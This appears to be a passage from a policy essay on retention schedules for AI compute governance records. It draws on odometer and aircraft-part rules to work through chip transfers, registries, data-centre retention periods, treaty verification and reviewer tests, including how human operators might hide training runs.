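Dealers must keep copies of odometer disclosure statements for five years, a rule still in force in February 2026 according to CustomsMobile's *Odometer disclosure statement retention*. States with electronic titles must keep each title until a new one replaces it or the vehicle is destroyed, and then for five more years. Texas asked for three years and California for four, but NHTSA considered five necessary to detect and prosecute fraud.

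Investigators use these statements as a paper trail. A reading lower than an earlier one is an obvious warning, but a careful fraudster can avoid it. If a car is sold at 60,000 miles, driven to 160,000 and wound back to 80,000 before the next sale, both titles look normal. A garage's record from the years in between could expose the fraud. Winding back a digital odometer takes minutes with the right software, so chips should report their counters at least monthly. An owner could then hide only about a month of use this way.

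NHTSA's experience also shows the risk of exempting old machines. In 1988, it stopped requiring mileage disclosure for cars over ten years old, partly because buyers of such cars didn't rely much on mileage. Cars then began to last longer, and their average age rose from 7.6 years to 11.7 by 2017. In a 2013 study, the vehicle-history company CARFAX found that cars aged 14 to 15 were the most likely to have had their odometers wound back. Disclosure is now required for a car's first 20 years, starting with 2011 models, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*.

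It is less certain whether the longer duty is worth its cost. NHTSA estimated that it would cost up to $5.4 million a year from 2029 and save buyers $7.5 million if it deterred 5% of odometer rollbacks on the affected cars. The 5% is an assumption, and at the maximum cost the duty would have to deter at least 3.6% of those rollbacks to break even.

### Life-limited aircraft parts

Some aircraft parts must be replaced after a set number of flying hours, flights or other units of use. Under eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts*, anyone who removes such a part must control it in a way that deters its use beyond the limit, usually by recording its part number, serial number and use so far. If they later sell the part, the record must go with it, unless they have first damaged the part beyond repair.

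The FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002) explains that a part's current total is normally enough to show how much life remains, so the record doesn't have to contain the part's whole history. An exception is a part that has different limits on different aircraft. One manufacturer fits an identical tail rotor blade to two helicopter models, and once a blade has flown on the model with the lower limit, that limit applies. The next owner therefore needs to know which models the blade has flown on. Similarly, if a chip moved to a country that limited training but not inference, its record would need separate totals for the two.

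The rule requires the update when the part is removed because the records of its use are easiest to find then. For the same reason, a chip's final reading should be taken before the chip goes into a warehouse.

A part can't return to service if nobody can establish its current status. Banning every chip with a missing record would be hard on honest buyers. A regulator could instead assume that the chip ran at full speed for the whole missing period and count those hours against the last registered owner, who would have a reason to keep the record.

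The FAA found aircraft parts beyond their limits during accident investigations and routine surveillance, and it saw scrapped parts reinstalled on aircraft. An overused chip doesn't cause an accident that would start an investigation, so a chip registry would depend more on routine checks.

Aircraft owners must also keep records for the whole aircraft. eCFR's *Maintenance records* sets a short period for details of past work and no end date for totals:

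| Record | Kept by | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Odometer statement | Dealer | 5 years |
| Electronic vehicle title | State | Until 5 years after replacement or the vehicle's destruction |
| Details of aircraft maintenance | Owner or operator | 1 year, or until other work repeats or supersedes it |
| Aircraft's total hours and status of life-limited parts | Owner or operator, then the buyer | No end date; passes with the aircraft |

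### A chip transfer step by step

Shavit's registry of chip owners needs an update whenever someone resells or damages a chip, and the serial-number check during inspections also helps to show that the owner hasn't secretly sold it. Combined with the car and aircraft rules, this suggests the following procedure for the sale in January 2030:

1. The seller copies any remaining logs from the chip. The chip then signs a final reading with its serial number, working hours and FLOP count.
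2. The seller signs a statement that the reading is correct, or explains what is wrong with it, and attaches any repair certificates and tampering alerts.
3. The buyer takes a new reading on delivery and signs it.
4. The seller gives up its access key and the buyer installs a new one. The chip keeps its built-in signing key, so that an inspector can link its later readings to the earlier ones.
5. The registry compares both readings with the chip's last monthly report, records the new owner and sends each party a receipt.

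The second reading can show whether anyone used the chips in transit. If 10,000 H100s arrive after three weeks with 400 more working hours each, someone has used 4 million chip-hours, more than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. Both readings would be easier to falsify until chips have tamper-resistant meters.

The seller keeps its transcripts, snapshots and telemetry until their respective retention periods end. The chip may still hold hashes of the seller's snapshots. The buyer should have to let an inspector read these hashes, but the seller should have to produce the snapshots themselves.

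Aviation law divides this responsibility differently. According to Angle of Attack, a flight-training site, a buyer may let the seller keep some of an aircraft's maintenance records but must still make them available to inspectors. That rule would be unfair to the buyer of a used AI chip, who has no right to see the seller's training data and may be unable to make the seller produce the records.

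The number of transfers should be manageable. If the world had 10 million AI chips and each changed hands once every four years, there would be 2.5 million transfers a year. A data centre could report thousands of them in one file. By comparison, NHTSA estimates that Americans make at least 40 million odometer disclosures a year.

### Bankruptcy, export and scrapping

When an operator goes bankrupt, someone will probably buy its chips, but there may be no buyer for its logs. The inspector would still have the monthly totals, but whoever sells the chips should have to take final readings before the registry accepts the new owners.

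When chips are resold, their detailed usage logs shouldn't go to the buyer, who may be a competitor of the seller. An independent archive could hold encrypted copies for the rest of the retention period. Disk storage for telemetry is cheap, so a small deposit paid when an operator registers its chips could cover the cost. A buyer that also takes over the seller's models should receive their training records, since it may train those models further.

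A known reexport restarts the US retention period for a chip's transaction records, but those records don't show how much the chip has been used. The registry in the country the chip leaves should therefore keep its entry open until a registry elsewhere confirms its arrival with a matching usage reading. Otherwise, the chip could pass through a country that has no registry and return with a new history, much as American car sellers used to hide high mileage by retitling cars in states with weak controls.

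A dishonest operator could also hide chips by reporting them as destroyed and continuing to run them. Shavit suggests investigating when an owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. It would be safer for the inspector to check the serial numbers of large batches and then watch the chips being destroyed. The FAA recommends destroying or permanently marking aircraft parts before selling them as scrap, but it has no power to make owners destroy their property. A compute rule could avoid that problem by letting owners keep old chips, provided the chips stay on the register.

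### Replaced boards and rented chips

An AI chip's usage log may be stored in a separate memory on the board that holds the chip. If a repairer moves the chip to a new board, the log could restart from zero. The registry should therefore track the chip by its serial number and list each board separately. The repairer can copy the old total to the new board or, if the old memory is unreadable, enter the total from the repair certificate. If the repairer replaces the chip, the old chip's record stays open until someone destroys that chip, and the new chip gets its own record.

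Repairs that don't change a chip's total need less paperwork. The aircraft rule exempts a part that is removed for maintenance and put back on the same aircraft, provided its life status hasn't changed and the aircraft wasn't used while the part was off. A similar exception could cover a chip that returns to the same server with the same reading.

When a chip's owner rents it out, the renter knows what it computed, but the owner may know only how long it was rented. Car leasing has a similar problem. For leases of four months or more, the customer must give the leasing company a signed mileage statement before the car changes ownership. The company keeps that statement for five years after it transfers the car.

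A four-month minimum would be far too long for a large cluster, so a threshold in chip-hours would work better. If the threshold were 280,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs, a customer renting 10,000 chips would reach it in 28 hours. For rentals above the threshold, the owner and the customer would both sign the readings at the start and end of the rental. The owner would keep the chip's record, and the customer would keep the training transcript.

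### What should stay with the chip

Usage totals take up little space, so secrecy is a better reason than storage cost to limit what the buyer receives. Hourly summaries from a batch of used chips could show a competitor when the seller started its large runs and how long they took. The buyer needs only the chip's identity, its lifetime usage total, any breakdown the law requires, and its repair and tampering history. The registry can keep the monthly totals as part of the inspector's share of the records, which is already kept for as long as the rule applies.

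A compute rule should set when owners can stop keeping their own copies of these basic records. If it copied the five-year period for electronic car titles, the owner of a chip installed in January 2026 and destroyed in January 2033 would have to keep its records until January 2038. The period should be longer if usage totals must be kept for more than five years. It should start only when the chip is destroyed, because an owner can switch a retired chip back on.

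## A worked retention schedule for one data centre

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s in one data centre, and a law requires it to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. At peak speed, a run of that size takes about 28 million chip-hours, so the whole centre could finish one in under twelve days. The company needs a schedule setting how long to keep each kind of record and when that period starts. The chip count, the threshold and the delays below are assumptions that a regulator using this method should replace with its own.

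### How long the first day's records must last

| Term | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| L, length of the run | 9 months | Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months, rounded up |
| G, release gap | 6 months | GPT-4's gap |
| D, detection delay | 36 months | Upper end of the range for ZTE |
| I, time to secure the records | 12 months | A guess that allows for a court dispute over access |

These add up to 63 months. If the run starts on 1 January 2029, it ends on 30 September and the model appears at the end of March 2030. Someone becomes suspicious three years later, and the inspector secures the records on 1 April 2034.

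If the law counts five years from each record's creation, the operator can delete the first day's records on 1 January 2034, three months too early. By April, all the records from January to March 2029 could be gone, which is a third of the run. If the run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate, the surviving records would add up to only 0.8 × 10²⁶, and it would look as if the company never had to declare the run. Counting five years from the end of the run protects all the records until 30 September 2034, with six months to spare.

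If suspicion takes five years to arise, the inspector needs the first day's records for 87 months, or 78 months from the end of the run. A five-year retention period is then too short from either starting point. Seven years from the end of the run would be enough, again with six months to spare.

The table shows this case and the effect of doubling each starting value.

| Change | Months from the first day | Months from the end of the run | Five years from the end of the run |
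|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 54 | 6 months to spare |
| D = 60 | 87 | 78 | 18 months short |
| L doubled to 18 | 72 | 54 | 6 months to spare |
| G doubled to 12 | 69 | 60 | Just enough |
| D doubled to 72 | 99 | 90 | 30 months short |
| I doubled to 24 | 75 | 66 | 6 months short |

A longer run doesn't change the retention period if that period starts when the run ends, so the regulator doesn't need to predict how long declared runs will last. The detection delay matters most and is supported by the weakest evidence.

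The regulator has more control over I. If an informal request were enough to stop deletion, as it is under BIS's *Part 762*, the inspector might need only the month assumed in the earlier examples. The total would then fall to 43 months from the end of the run, and a four-year retention period would be enough.

All four starting values are cautious, so most cases should need much less. The earlier example with more typical values came to 19 months.

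### Runs that nobody declares

A retention period that starts at the end of a run works only if the operator admits the run took place. An operator could hide a 14-month run by logging it as about 60 separate week-long experiments. The retention period for each week's records would then start at the end of that week, and the earliest records would expire more than a year before the last.

The records that an inspector uses to find hidden runs therefore have to last for the whole delay, counted from their creation. Suppose a 14-month run crosses the threshold on its last day, suspicion takes another seven years to arise, and securing the records takes a year. The earliest records must then last 14 + 84 + 12 = 110 months, so a ten-year retention period leaves ten months to spare. If yearly inspections reduce the seven years to five, the total is 86 months, and eight years is enough.

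### The schedule

Storage costs are for one copy, at €500 per 28 TB disk. The transcript figure assumes that all the chips spend the year training six models at a time, each with 405 billion weights, and that the operator saves one checkpoint a day. The traffic figure assumes that every chip answers users all year. The chips can't do both all year, so the real total would be lower than the sum.

| Record | Holder | Keep for | Produce within | What suspends deletion | Storage for a year's records |
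|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly totals and job lists | Operator | 10 years from creation | 1 day | A request from the inspector | 0.9 TB, under €500 |
| Telemetry, five seconds from each minute | Operator | 8 years from creation | 2 days | A request, a failed inspection or a whistleblower's report | 0.2 PB, under €4,000 |
| Transcripts and weight snapshots of declared runs | Operator | 5 years from the end of the run, and until the inspector has verified the total | 7 days for one run | The same | 34 PB, €600,000 |
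| Transcripts and weight snapshots of other runs | Operator | 1 year from the end of the run | 7 days for one run | The same, or the model's release, or a random freeze | Included above |
| Prompts and other traffic | Operator | 2 weeks from creation at most | 2 days | An order approved by a court or independent body | 48 PB at any time, €860,000 |
| Hashes and monthly totals | Inspector | As long as the rule applies | – | – | Under 1 GB |
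| Each chip's identity and lifetime usage | Owner | 10 years from the chip's destruction | 1 day | A missing or disputed reading | Under 1 GB |

**Totals and job lists** are kept longest because inspectors need them to notice a hidden run, and they cost almost nothing to store. If the hidden run took 28 months instead of 14, inspectors would need its first records to be kept for 124 months, four months longer than the schedule requires.

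Telemetry can reveal something about how a company's models work, so it is kept for only eight years, and that period relies on yearly inspections finding hidden runs sooner. The operator should choose the five seconds at random, because otherwise it could fit secret training into the gaps. If securing the records took two years instead of one, eight years would be two months too short.

The 54-month calculation applies to transcripts and snapshots of **declared runs**, and further training from a run's weights restarts the period. The operator must also keep whatever an inspector needs to repeat the computation. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's ten-year rule for documents doesn't require the model itself to stay usable. This schedule should therefore cover copies of the software and a few working chips of each type. Otherwise,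 inspectors might be unable to test the transcripts, even if they are genuine.

**Other runs** are mostly experiments. If the operator releases a model from one of these runs six months after training, the release freezes its records while they still exist, and the five-year period then applies to them. If the operator waited twelve months, the records would expire on the day of release. The operator could also log a final run as an experiment and never release the model, so inspectors should freeze a random 5% of these records, as suggested earlier.

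**Traffic** is kept for two weeks to help check that chips reported as answering users really did so. The first week is for the daily random checks suggested earlier, and the second is for resolving mismatches. Keeping traffic for four weeks would double the storage to about 97 PB and expose users' text for longer. Privacy is the main reason to keep the period short, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds only about 0.01% to the cost of running the models.

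US federal agencies have used a similar split for network security records. The National Archives' *GRS 3.2 FY22 revision review package* tells agencies to destroy full copies of network traffic after 72 hours and event logs after 30 months, but they may keep either longer if their work requires it. Seventy-two hours would be too short for this data centre, because the inspector needs time to draw a sample and repeat the computation.

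The company keeps **the chip's own record** for ten years after the chip is destroyed, so that the record doesn't expire before the chip's last hourly totals. If the company sells used chips abroad, it also has to follow export rules. CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* reproduces a rule that requires companies to keep shipping papers for five years from the date of export, or longer if another agency requires it. A compute rule should also allow for longer periods required by other rules, except for prompts and customer data, which need a maximum retention period.

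### Searchable and archived records

The operator can keep some records on slower storage. The Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Staff can use searchable logs immediately, but may have to restore retrievable ones from an archive first.

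The data centre's totals should stay searchable for all ten years because they take up only about 9 TB, a third of one disk. Telemetry could move to an archive after a year. A year of it fills eight disks, and reading all eight in parallel takes about 31 hours, which is within the two-day deadline. The transcripts and snapshots of a three-month run on 16,384 chips would fill about 49 disks. An operator that can read ten disks at a time needs six and a half days, so a seven-day deadline is feasible but leaves only half a day to spare.

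The federal rule replaced a 2021 rule that required agencies to keep most logs in active storage for 12 months and in an archive for another 18. The Office of Management and Budget concluded that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The compute regulator should therefore review the schedule every few years and shorten the period for any record that inspectors never use.

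### A treaty between rivals

Under a treaty between rival states, the inspector may want to check old declarations long after anyone could face a penalty, so the operator should keep totals and job lists for as long as the treaty lasts. Thirty years of hourly totals for this data centre would take about 26 TB, which fits on one disk.

The treaty may also come to cover smaller runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a halt that could last decades, notes that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. A threshold that fell at the same rate would go from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A run that nobody had to declare in 2029 could therefore have produced a model that the treaty would restrict in 2032. Inspectors would need the job lists to identify operators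 that might have such models.

The operator can keep the transcripts in its own country for the same five years, but the inspector shouldn't wait that long to use them. A government willing to break the treaty may also be willing to destroy evidence, and a freeze order would only warn that government. The treaty could require the inspector to test every declared run within 90 days and treat a missing transcript as a violation. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could set up a registry of training transcripts in less than a year, so this requirement could take effect early.

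Random chip inspections would matter more too. By Shavit's formula, with 100,000 chips and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 75 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a year-long run at least twice the threshold within 30 days of its end. A government could spread the run over several companies, so Shavit suggests treating all operators as one. For 10 million chips and a slightly higher threshold, his table gives about 6,000 inspections a year. Six people could do this at his rate of at least 1,000 chips per inspector a year. These estimates are for chips with secure logging, which do not yet exist.

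If several data centres share a run, the five years must start on the day the last one finishes training. Otherwise, a site that finished its part early could delete its records before the others. An inspector may take chips to a neutral site after the operator has removed any sensitive storage, so the hashes have to be in memory that stays with the chip.

### A cloud provider with many customers

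If the company rents out its chips, it may have totals, job lists and telemetry but no training transcripts. The rental contract should require any customer with a declared run to keep its transcript for five years after the run ends, and to deposit an encrypted copy in case the customer goes out of business.

The provider should keep the identities of large customers for the same five years. A reasonable minimum for counting a customer as large is 2.8 million chip-hours, about a tenth of what a run at the threshold needs. A customer renting 10,000 chips would reach it in twelve days. A customer could still stay below it by training for a while with one provider and then moving the weights to the next, and eleven providers would be enough to finish the run. Each provider should therefore report its larger customers' monthly chip-hours to the inspector, starting well below this minimum, so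 that the inspector can add up each customer's use across providers.

Current cloud settings would not meet this schedule. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud keeps logs of who accessed data for 30 to 400 days, depending on the settings, and customers have to turn most of these logs on. Google's Vertex AI service keeps prompts for 90 days if a classifier flags them as suspicious, and OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Even 400 days is only about a quarter of the 54 months set for a declared run in this schedule.

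Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers store their own prompt data and exempting small customers from storage. The inspector would check the identities of a random sample of exempt customers, in case one large customer was posing as many small ones. But small customers might not notice if the provider used a smaller model than it claimed. The provider could then overstate the chip-hours used to answer their prompts and use the difference for secret training. The exemption should therefore cover only a small share of the centre's total chip-hours.

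### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer, who might work for the regulator or an outside auditor, can test whether an operator follows the schedule. The reviewer could start by asking for a record that is about to expire, such as the hourly totals for one chip from nine years and eleven months ago, or for the oldest record if the data centre is newer than that. The reviewer should give the operator only one clue, such as a serial number, a job number or a project name, and time the answer. BIS similarly requires exporters that store records as digital images to have systems that can find every record of a transaction from a party's name, a country or a document number.

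The reviewer then computes the record's hash and compares it with the hash the inspector received when the record was new. For traffic, the operator also needs an index that shows which prompts each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one hash covers 150 messages with one token each. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The secure facility then needs both prompts from the operator to reproduce the hash. For a transcript, the reviewer should also have the facility repeat a short segment of training, because a matching hash doesn't prove that the old software still works.

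To check deletion, the reviewer picks expired batches of prompts at random and looks for them in the main storage and the backups. If the operator failed to delete 1% of its expired batches, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer should also ask which line of the schedule allowed each deletion. US federal agencies need an approved schedule to destroy logs, even after the retention period set by another rule has ended, according to the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*. Requiring two people to approve each deletion, as the Office of Management and Budget does at its highest level of log management, would make it harder for one employee to destroy evidence.

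Next, the reviewer traces one resold chip from its purchase to its current owner. The seller's final reading, the buyer's first reading and the registry's monthly totals should agree. Choosing the chip from the manufacturer's sales records is better than choosing it from the operator's list, because an operator hiding a chip would leave it off. The reviewer can also pick a chip in the data centre and check that the registry names the right owner.

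Finally, the reviewer looks for periods that no inspection covered. Suppose the chips can store 15 months of hourly summaries, and an inspector read them on 1 January 2030 and again on 1 September 2031. The second reading goes back only to 1 June 2030, so nobody has read the chips' own records for the five months before that. At peak speed, the centre could have completed about 13 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The reviewer should have the operator preserve its totals and telemetry for those months until the inspector has checked them against the hashes.
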